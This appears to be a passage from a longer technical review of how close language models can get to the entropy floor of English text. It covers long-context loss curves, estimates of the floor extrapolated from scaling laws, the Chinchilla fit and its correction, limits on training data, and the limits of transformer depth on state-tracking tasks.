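Shannon thought the entropy levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with contexts a hundred times as long. They used four models: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each, Qwen3 with 8 billion, and a model of their own with 1.7 billion, trained on far less data. For each model, they averaged the loss at each position over tens of thousands of long texts.

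On web pages from C4, the loss at 100 characters was within Shannon's range. It was still falling slowly for every model at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, although they use different tokenizers and one is about eight times as large as the other two. This suggests the curve reflects the text and not a peculiarity of one model. Their agreement doesn't show that the models have reached the lowest possible loss, because transformers trained on similar data may all miss the same patterns.

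Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters on the C4 pages occurred a given distance apart. One character still carried a small amount of information about another thousands of characters away. The amount was too large to be sampling error, given about a billion samples.

As the context grows, the model predicts a larger share of tokens with near certainty, probably including names and phrases that the page has already used. This accounts for about half of the drop in its average uncertainty. The rest comes from a gradual drop in uncertainty about the other tokens.

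The curve for web pages is harder to interpret because each sample began within 100 characters of the start of its page, so passages with more context also came later on the page. Later passages may be easier to predict for other reasons, such as pages often ending in lists or reader comments. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to score the same passage with different amounts of context.

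Errors in the models could also hide part of the benefit of context. As Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, but its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. If models learn to use distant text last, their loss is probably furthest above the floor at long contexts. The floor may then fall faster than the measured curves as context grows.

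The entropy per character might fall to zero as the context grows. Hilberg, who reanalysed Shannon's data, argued that it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the context length, which would mean a tenfold fall between 100 and 10,000 characters. The models' loss falls much more slowly, but Scheibner and colleagues point out that a curve with no plateau could still have a limit of zero. De Giuli's theory, which derives statistical properties of language from randomly generated grammars, reproduces the dependence on context under fairly mild assumptions, so such a curve may need no special explanation.

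Loss on poetry was much higher than on web pages or Wikipedia articles, and it seemed to reach a genuine plateau. One page of a poem may really reveal little about the next. But the researchers followed poetry only to 2,048 tokens, half as far as the other texts, and used a tenth as many samples as for web pages. They also say they can't tell whether differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. If a model was trained on few long poems, its loss might level off because it never learned to use their structure.

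### Extrapolating to the floor

Researchers use extrapolation to estimate the lowest possible loss, because an upper bound doesn't show how far below it that loss is. They measure the loss of models of different sizes, fit a formula in which the loss falls towards a constant as the models grow, and take that constant as their estimate.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated 0.317 nats per byte this way, using the average losses of 28 groups of similar models from five families. Each model had between about 70 million and 15 billion parameters. Because all the models were predicting the same recent web pages, the researchers fitted the same constant to every family but let the families approach it at different rates. They found a range of 0.260 to 0.352 by fixing the constant at other values, refitting everything else and keeping the values that matched the data nearly as well. They then lowered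 the upper end to 0.334 because the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already reached that loss on the same pages.

How close today's models are to perfect prediction depends heavily on where the floor lies in this range. The table shows the losses of five large base models in bits per byte, and how far each loss is above two possible floors. None of these models was used in the fit.

| Base model | Loss on recent web pages | Excess if the floor is 0.458 (best fit) | Excess if the floor is 0.375 (low end) |
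|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.527 | 0.070 | 0.152 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.509 | 0.051 | 0.133 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.491 | 0.033 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.481 | 0.024 | 0.106 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has eliminated almost four fifths of Qwen2.5-72B's excess loss if we use the best-fitting floor, and less than half if we use the lower one. Neither figure measures how much ability the remaining excess represents. An excess of 0.024 bits per byte adds up to 71 bits on a page of 3,000 bytes. A model could lose that much by failing 16 of the two-digit factoring puzzles described earlier, or equally by making a tiny error on every word.

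These figures are for short passages of at most 1,024 tokens, or a little under 5,000 bytes. The curves from Scheibner and colleagues suggest that the minimum loss is lower when a model has more context.

In the same paper, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a separate estimate of the floor, 0.593 bits per byte, for a predictor that sees at most 512 bytes. They made it for a study of small models that read one byte at a time, by extrapolating the losses of published models under the same 512-byte limit. The lowest of those losses was Kimi K2's, at 0.638. The study used web pages selected for educational quality. Because the text differs as well as the context, the difference between 0.593 and 0.458 doesn't measure how much the extra context lowers the floor.

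### Why a fitted constant is not a measured entropy

The range before the adjustment, 0.260 to 0.352, included values that couldn't be right, because an existing model had already scored below them. For some comparisons on the C4 pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept an earlier fitted floor of 0.437 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5 also scores below that, at 0.417. Those pages date from 2019, so GLM-4.5 may have trained on some of them. Its score therefore isn't a clean refutation, but it does show that 0.437 isn't a limit on prediction.

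The estimate of the floor is fragile because it describes models far larger than any of those fitted. Two formulas can agree over the measured sizes and differ at larger ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a formula with one term that shrinks with model size to a formula with two, and neither consistently predicted the losses better. They call the uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results. They treat their range as a test of how sensitive those results are to the floor, not as a full confidence interval, because it leaves out other sources of error, such as which pages they happened to sample.

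Even if the formula fit perfectly, its constant would include every error that extra parameters don't remove in these five transformer families. Any weakness that transformers share at every size would look like randomness in the text, and so would text that only a long computation could predict. Errors of this kind would put the constant above the true floor. A formula with the wrong shape could put it on either side, whereas a model's loss is always above the floor.

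### What the predictor cannot see

The floor also depends on what the predictor is allowed to see. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes the floor as the uncertainty left by information that shaped the text but is missing from the input. Write X for the text so far, Y for the continuation and C for everything else that influenced the writer. The uncertainty about Y given X is then the sum of two parts:

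H(Y | X) = I(C; Y | X) + H(Y | X, C)

The first part is how much information C would add about the continuation for someone who already had X. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who had both. Majumdar in effect sets the second part to zero, which assumes that anyone who knew everything behind a text would know the text. A model computes its probabilities from X, and no amount of computation can extract information that X doesn't contain.

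A journalist who watched last night's football match begins a report on it and types the score, "3–1". A model that has read only the opening sentence can at best predict the score from how often such teams produce such results. If it correctly gives 3–1 a probability of 8%, its loss on the score is 3.6 bits. If a table of last night's results is placed before the report, the loss drops almost to zero, although neither the report nor the model has changed. By contrast, a model can learn a settled fact, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, in training and doesn't need to find it in the context.

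Majumdar divides the information missing from a model's input into what someone could supply and what no one could. A model that lacks either kind can't distinguish its effects from chance. A match result, the rest of a company's code or a patient's further test results exist somewhere, and adding them to the input lowers the minimum possible loss. But an author's unrecorded reasons for preferring one image to another can't be looked up.

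The floor varies by genre. In the estimates of Zhong and colleagues, machine-written children's stories have the lowest entropy and modern poetry the highest, with other fiction in between. This is partly because a simple story leaves its writer fewer choices the reader can't anticipate. Even text with a single correct meaning leaves some choices open. As Majumdar notes, a complete specification determines what a program must do but not what its author will call the variables. A model could therefore write a correct program every time and still have a loss well above zero on other people's programs.

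Near-perfect prediction is thus less demanding than some of Yudkowsky's examples suggest. To predict a paper's results section as well as possible, a model would have to give each outcome the probability that the earlier sections and existing knowledge justify. That might still take better judgement than any scientist has, but the model wouldn't have to know how the experiment came out. Yudkowsky's list of hashes is different, because if only one plausible text matches a hash, the context already determines the answer. Failing to find it then adds to the excess loss, not to the floor.

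## How fast more parameters and more data close the gap

Researchers estimate the floor by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as parameters, data or computation grow. The same formulas predict how much of each it would take to get closer to the floor. All the published fits imply that near-perfect prediction would require very large resources, but their estimates of the amount differ by factors of ten or more.

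### The formula and its constants

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the floor. A/N^a is the excess loss from having too few parameters, which would remain even with unlimited text. B/D^b is the excess loss from having too little text, which would remain however large the model was. The exponents a and b determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, each doubling of N cuts A/N^a by about a fifth.

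Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the five constants to the final losses. They wanted to know how a developer with a fixed computing budget should choose between a larger model and more text, since training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

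The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original figures, and found that the formula didn't fit them. This was partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Their program for finding the constants had also stopped too early. The published confidence intervals were a warning sign, because intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

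The published fit and the corrected one, in nats per token, are:

2022: L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected constants imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which matches how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. Their formula had implied about 70. Both fits are dated because they describe models that are small by current standards, but they clearly show how to relate improvements in prediction to the parameters and data required.

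### What a tenfold cut costs

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, its excess loss is 0.083 from limited parameters and 0.163 from limited text, or about 0.25 nats per token in total. With the corrected constants, the two terms are 0.081 and 0.075, or about 0.16 in total. The two fits predict similar total losses, 1.94 and 1.97, but differ in how much of that loss is excess.

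Suppose we want to cut both terms to a tenth. For A/N^a to shrink tenfold, N^a has to grow tenfold, so N has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a). Likewise, D has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/b). With the 2022 exponents, this means about 870 times as many parameters and 3,700 times as much data, or 61 trillion parameters and 5.2 quadrillion tokens. Training would take over three million times as much computation.

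With the corrected exponents, the model would need about 750 times the parameters (53 trillion), 540 times the data (760 trillion tokens) and 400,000 times the computation. The correction reduces the data requirement to about a seventh. Small changes in an exponent have large effects. The corrected value of b has a standard error of 0.02, and raising or lowering b by that much changes the factor of 540 to 390 or 780.

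Under the 2022 fit, the enlarged model would have a loss of about 1.71. Under the corrected fit, no increase in parameters or data could bring the loss that low, because the floor is 1.82.

Increasing only the parameters or only the data would not close the gap. In the corrected fit, an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would still have almost half of Chinchilla's excess loss. Halving the excess by increasing both takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the data, or about 50 times the computation. Each further halving takes about 50 times more computation again.

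### What newer fits imply

Most of the more recent fits suggest that the tenfold cut would take larger increases in parameters or data. The table gives the increases required under five of them. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used earlier results on the C4 web pages and assumed that the two exponents were equal. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that unlimited computation could reach with different amounts of text, so their formula has only a data term. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, whose estimate of the floor the previous section used, fitted only a term for model size, separately for each family of public models.

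| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Parameters for a tenfold cut | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 870 times | 3,700 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 680 times | 680 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 750 times | 540 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | – | 0.23 to 0.24 | – | 15,000 to 22,000 times |
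| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026 | 0.19 to 0.31 | – | 1,600 to 170,000 times | – |

The last two rows need some caution. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was trained on almost a thousand times as many. The formula fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues has no separate term for data, so a model family whose larger models had too little training text would appear to improve slowly with size. Their exponents also depend on the assumed floor. If the true floor is lower, the same measurements imply a smaller exponent, and closing the gap would require an even greater increase in model size.

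### How much text there is

Even the less demanding of the two requirements worked out above, 760 trillion tokens, is about 50 times the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. There may not be that much human writing to train on. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026.

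The stock of text also grows slowly, which makes text a harder constraint than computation. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text increases by 3% a year, while the computation spent on training base models increases fourfold. At those rates, text takes 23 years to double and computation takes six months. If computation kept growing at that rate, it would reach the corrected fit's 400,000-fold increase in just over nine years.

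Developers can get more out of the available text by training on it several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but that further passes quickly become less useful. Four passes over 15 trillion tokens would therefore help almost as much as 60 trillion new tokens, which is about 8% of the requirement.

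Too many passes actually make predictions worse, because the model starts memorising details that don't carry over to new text. Justin Lovelace and colleagues modelled this in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) by adding a penalty to Hoffmann's formula. With U for the number of different tokens and R for the number of passes, their version is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × R)^b + P × (R − 1)^d × (N/U^g)^k

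The penalty is zero for a single pass. It grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text increases. Using a larger model or more passes therefore reduces the loss in one way but raises it through the penalty, and at some point the penalty outweighs the benefit.

### If computation were free

Kim and colleagues tested how far unlimited computation could make up for limited text. They trained transformers on only 200 million tokens of web text, so that they could use far more computation per token than developers normally do. At first they followed standard practice, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually increased the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75 nats per token.

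They then strengthened weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages the model from fitting details of a few passages. For the largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size, larger models were always better. The losses of four sizes fitted the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. This suggests that even an infinitely large model trained this way on 200 million tokens would have a loss of 3.43.

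However, the researchers got below the supposed limit of 3.43 with an ensemble of three small models, each with 300 million parameters. They trained the models separately on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of passages, and averaged their predictions. The fitted limit for an unlimited number of these models was 3.34, or 3.27 when each model trained for more passes over the text with less weight decay. The fitted limit was 3.17 when both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

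A single small transformer, and not only an ensemble, can predict new text better than the fitted limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large transformer trained in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for their best single model of that size trained without this step. The limit therefore came from the training recipe, not from the architecture or the amount of human text. Researchers' estimates of the floor could contain a similar error, since they also come from enlarging models under particular recipes.

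The 3.17 is less certain than these measured results because it comes from extrapolating twice. The researchers first estimated a limit for infinitely many models at each of four sizes, then fitted another curve to those four limits. To match 3.17, their original recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as that recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

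Better recipes don't seem to make the curve steeper. Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three recipes. If that holds for larger amounts, a better recipe has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. With these exponents, a recipe equivalent to five times the data removes only about a third of the excess that comes from limited text.

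Follow-up studies confirm that such limits depend on the training recipe. Baron and colleagues applied Lovelace's formula to a collection of 100 million tokens and found that the best achievable loss starts to rise after a fairly modest amount of computation, because extra computation can go only toward a larger model or more passes over the data, and both increase the penalty. They removed the problem by adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the model's size and the number of passes, and by using ensembles. The earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations. Theirs reached 3.27 with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

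Min (2026) found in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each change to its parameters, also matters. Smaller batches make the changes noisier, which probably discourages memorisation. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, smaller batches raised the best number of passes over the text from 8 to 20. Further changes, such as joining the documents together in new combinations on each pass, raised it to 32. The loss fell from 3.12 to 2.95.

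Small batches require many more training steps, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens could take over 20 years to get close to its best loss. Extra processors would shorten this only partly, so the results for unlimited computation also assume almost unlimited time.

Other methods give smaller gains or need less compute. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues hid random parts of the input during training and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. In *q0* (2026), Bishwas Mandal and colleagues built on an older method that saves copies of a model at several points in one training run and uses them as an ensemble, so that separate runs aren't needed. Ensembles may also become more useful as models grow. Ravanbakhsh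 and colleagues found that as model size increases, the part of the excess loss that an ensemble removes shrinks more slowly than the part it leaves.

For a deliberately generous estimate of these gains combined, suppose four passes over 15 trillion tokens count as 60 trillion, and the whole fivefold gain found by Kim and colleagues applies on top of that. The corpus would then be worth about 310 trillion new tokens, which is still less than half of what the corrected fit requires and about 6% of what the 2022 fit requires. This estimate also assumes that a gain estimated on 200 million tokens holds for a corpus 75,000 times larger.

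### Why the curves are unreliable near the floor

Like the estimates of the floor, these parameter and data requirements come from extending curves far beyond the models used to fit them. The runs Hoffmann and colleagues used for fitting went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. By the corrected fit, even a run at both limits would have been about 0.25 nats above the floor. The tenfold cut would leave an excess of 0.016 nats, and no measurements near that level exist to check the curve.

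Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, to measure how much equally good fits can disagree. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to each set in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They compared the predictions for models trained with 300 times as much computation as the largest run. Depending on the set, the predicted computation needed to reach the same loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 to 146.

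Part of that ambiguity comes from poor searching for the best fit. The usual method left a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible one. But some ambiguity remains even with better searching. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit but implied a 75-fold difference in computation. The tenfold cut requires extrapolating by a factor of hundreds of thousands, so the uncertainty there is presumably larger. The problem also occurs with image-generating models, where *Abra* (2026) reports that its training runs could not determine the five constants at all.

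Hoffmann and colleagues used scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and the laws are more dependable for that purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that their advice survives various changes to the analysis. Comparing a slightly larger model with slightly more text only requires knowing how the loss changes near the sizes already tried, while the compute needed for near-perfect prediction depends on what happens at sizes nobody has tried.

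The formula may also have the wrong form. Hoffmann's version adds a term for limited parameters to a term for limited data, so increasing either always helps. Majumdar derives a law in which only the larger term counts. If data is the scarcer resource, extra parameters barely improve prediction. The usual sum is a special case that applies when a developer keeps parameters and data in balance.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that Hoffmann's formula gives an infinite loss as the amount of text approaches zero, although a model that knows nothing can get a finite loss by guessing. Their own formula levels off at the loss of an uninformed guess and includes a term for memorisation. When they fitted it to five published sets of language-model runs, it predicted larger runs better than the other formulas they tried. Xu and colleagues found that a law in which model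 size and data interact fits repeated training much better than one that adds separate terms for each.

Changes in the training text can also shift a curve, though one well-known comparison is misleading. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that, for the same amount of computation, Hoffmann's formula gave a recommended size of 40 billion parameters for one collection of web text, while another of his methods gave 73 billion for C4. The figure of 40 billion came from the faulty constants. The corrected ones give about 72 billion, so the fitting error, rather than the text, seems to account for nearly all of the difference.

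In a cleaner comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, two families that differed in their training text, C4 and Dolma, had almost the same exponents, 0.253 and 0.246. Larger changes in the training text do matter. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studied mixtures of general text and a small specialised corpus repeated many times. The loss on new specialised text fell and then rose, and the constants had to vary with the proportions of the mixture. Developers who change the mixture between models, or during training as with Olmo 3, therefore can't assume that an old curve still applies.

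### Deriving the exponents from language

We could trust the extrapolations more if a theory explained the values of the exponents. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose such a theory for the data exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. In their theory, more training text helps mainly by letting a model use words further back.

The derivation starts from two properties of a collection of text. The first is how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The derivation assumes that if the model can use the previous n tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its limit shrinks in proportion to n^−γ. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance n between them grows. The derivation assumes that this correlation falls in proportion to n^−β.

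A model can learn only from correlations that stand out from chance. In a sample of P tokens, random variation in the counts of token pairs is roughly proportional to 1/√P. The correlation at distance n is therefore detectable only while n^−β is larger than P^−1/2, which gives a maximum useful distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is just the benefit of the more distant tokens that it can't yet use. Putting the maximum distance into n^−γ gives

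excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is γ/(2β). On TinyStories, the collection of machine-written children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325. Doubling the useful distance then takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess by a fifth. The predicted data exponent is 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141.

To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each collection. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths are the same curve on different scales, and they nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled them using γ and β. They adjusted no constant to make the predicted data exponent match the measured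 one. But the prediction depends partly on trained models, because nobody can measure γ by counting, so they had to estimate it from how a trained model's loss falls with context.

In an earlier theory, Havrilla and Liao (2024, *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*) instead relate the exponents to the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby data points vary. They predict a data exponent of 2/(2 + d) and a parameter exponent of 2/d. Using estimates of d from the vectors inside a trained model, they predicted data exponents within 0.02 of the measured ones on three datasets.

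One of those collections was TinyStories, for which Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent below 0.15, while the experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues supported a value near 0.185. Each theory fits its own experiments, but the same text gave different exponents in two training set-ups, so the exponents measured so far reflect the set-up as well as the text.

These exponents also can't replace those in Hoffmann's formula. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted power laws to the loss itself. This in effect treats the floor as zero and gives smaller exponents than fitting the excess above a positive floor. Their theory could predict how steeply the loss falls over a certain range without predicting where the loss levels off.

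Cagnetta and colleagues also tested only a short range. With the largest amounts of text they used, the useful distance was a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences, but Scheibner and colleagues found that context still helped at around 10,000 characters. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether their account holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. They suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponents, though on artificial languages a convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every position, has learned faster than a transformer.

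## What a fixed number of layers can compute and learn

Part of the fitted floor may come from text that is too hard for any transformer of practical size to predict. To find out whether such text exists, researchers study what transformers can compute in principle and what they learn to compute in training. Most of the results concern depth, the number of steps a computation must carry out in sequence.

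### Why a longer input adds no depth

In each layer of a transformer, all positions update their vectors at the same time, using only the vectors from the layer below. Information in a model with 32 layers therefore passes through 32 stages, whether the input has ten tokens or 65,536. A longer input only adds vectors to compute in parallel. This parallelism makes training on trillions of tokens affordable.

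Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of gates that each take some bits and output a single bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, whatever the input's length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The gates can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or whether most of their inputs are 1.

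Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision. For an input of n tokens, the number of bits in each stored number may grow only in proportion to log n. That is enough to label every position, since 16 bits can label 65,536 of them, but not to store a long document in one number. Earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that proofs that circuits can reproduce a transformer usually build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then join these circuits together. With a fixed number of layers, the joined circuit also has a fixed depth.

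Many of the impossibility claims that people draw from this theorem rest on unproven assumptions. To show that a transformer can't solve a problem in one pass, one also has to show that the problem lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal list systems of linear equations among the problems transformers can't solve, assuming that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most researchers believe this assumption, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved it.

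*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division, sorting and adding up many numbers as problems in TC0, so no theorem rules out multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a single pass. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) wrongly includes multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't compute. Circuits can add two numbers at fixed depth even without majority gates.

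If the precision stays constant as the input grows, a forward pass falls into AC0, a smaller class than TC0 that lacks majority gates. Circuits in AC0 can't compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture. On long random strings, they do barely better than guessing. Real models use constant precision, but 16 bits is about log₂ n for the longest inputs that Olmo 3 accepts, so TC0 seems the better description at practical lengths.

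### Following five books along a shelf

The standard test of depth is to read a list of n moves that rearrange some objects and name the final arrangement. For example, five books might start on a shelf in the order ABCDE. Move x takes the third book to the front, which gives CABDE. Move y takes the last book to the third place, which turns CABDE into CAEBD. Doing y before x would give EABCD instead, so the order of the moves matters.

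Moves like these can produce 60 of the 120 possible orders. These 60 rearrangements form a group called A5. In the usual version of the test, each move is drawn at random from the 60, so a guess is right 1.7% of the time.

Applying the moves one at a time takes n steps, but combining them first is faster. Doing x and then y is itself one of the 60 rearrangements, so a machine can merge moves 1 and 2 into one while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. It then merges the results in pairs and repeats until one move is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves. But each doubling of the list adds a round, while a TC0 circuit has a fixed depth.

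Some versions of the task have a shortcut. If each move turns a 60-position dial by some number of clicks, the final position depends only on the total number of clicks, not on the order of the moves. A circuit can count that total in a few layers of gates. The version with four books also has a shortcut, because the rearrangements break down into a fixed number of counting stages.

Five books don't break down in this way. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-book task is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n. If TC0 circuits could follow five books through lists of any length, they could solve every problem in NC1. Researchers believe NC1 is larger than TC0, but they haven't proved that either. The claim that a single pass can't follow five books depends on this conjecture.

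### How many layers a given length takes

The conjecture concerns lists of unlimited length, but every real context is finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how many layers are enough for lists of up to n moves:

layers = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula applies to any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, of which the shelf has 60. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves and 64 layers are enough for 16,384, so the smaller Olmo 3 model has enough layers for the first list and the larger one has enough for the second. (The paper's introduction gives 107 moves for 32 layers, which doesn't match the formula.) These numbers of layers are enough for at least these lengths, and a cleverer arrangement of the layers might handle longer lists.

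Merrill and Sabharwal also tested how far trained models get. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million random A5 lists of up to 1,024 moves. For each depth, they recorded the furthest position at which the best model still named the right arrangement at least 95% of the time. The results fitted the line

layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

so each doubling of the list took about five more layers. By this fit, a model needs about 32 layers to follow 1,024 moves.

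Widening the model helped far less. With six layers, doubling the length of each vector let the model follow only about seven more moves. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2^148 numbers to follow 1,024 moves.

A modern model is thus deep enough to follow quite long lists in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a construction for deciding whether a network of roads connects two towns. It handles 128 towns with 32 layers, but it also needs about two million blank tokens as working space. Based on another unproven conjecture, they expect that even a depth proportional to log n wouldn't be enough for some problems, including systems of linear equations.

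### The best accuracy without a chain

Loss is an average over many tokens, so it barely rises when a shallow circuit gets a problem wrong only on rare inputs. He et al. therefore define the ceiling of a task as the highest average accuracy that any circuit with a given fixed depth and a limited number of gates can reach on it. A ceiling of 1 means some shallow circuit is nearly always right. If the ceiling equals the accuracy of guessing, no shallow circuit is useful on long inputs.

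For the five-book task, the ceiling falls to 1/60 as the lists grow, if the conjecture is true. We can disguise any list by choosing random rearrangements h₀, h₁ and so on, and replacing each move gᵢ with "undo hᵢ₋₁, do gᵢ, do hᵢ". Each inserted rearrangement is undone at the start of the next move, so the result of the disguised list reveals the result of the original. But the disguised moves are completely random, so a circuit that did even slightly better than guessing on random lists could solve any list by trying many disguises and comparing the answers.

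He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer without a chain of thought. During training they supplied the correct arrangement after every move, so that a lack of feedback couldn't explain a failure. Two-layer networks could follow about 8 moves before their accuracy collapsed, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives only about 31 moves for eight layers. Deeper networks followed longer lists in both studies, but the exact lengths depend on how the researchers trained and scored the models.

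Four-layer networks that wrote down the arrangement after every move solved every list, including the longest tested, which had 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other networks were trained by reinforcement learning on lists of 32 moves and rewarded only for the final answer. They scored 71% to 80% with their chain and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

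The collapse after erasing is weaker evidence about depth than it looks, because accuracy also fell to chance on lists of eight moves, which four layers can handle, and on the 60-position dial, whose ceiling is 1. Networks that always had a chain to read during training never learned to answer without one. The evidence of a limit comes from the networks trained without a chain.

The same caution applies to the experiments on large models. A study by He and colleagues tested four open models trained to reason, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on competition problems. The models first wrote out their reasoning, then had to answer at once with filler in its place. On MATH-500, a set of 500 such problems, their scores fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, though they still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME,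 an American school competition, and 69 on the 2025 problems.

These figures show how much the models rely on their chains of thought. They don't rule out solving the problems in one pass, because nobody knows the highest score one pass could reach on either benchmark. Part of the loss may come from testing the models in a situation they weren't trained for.

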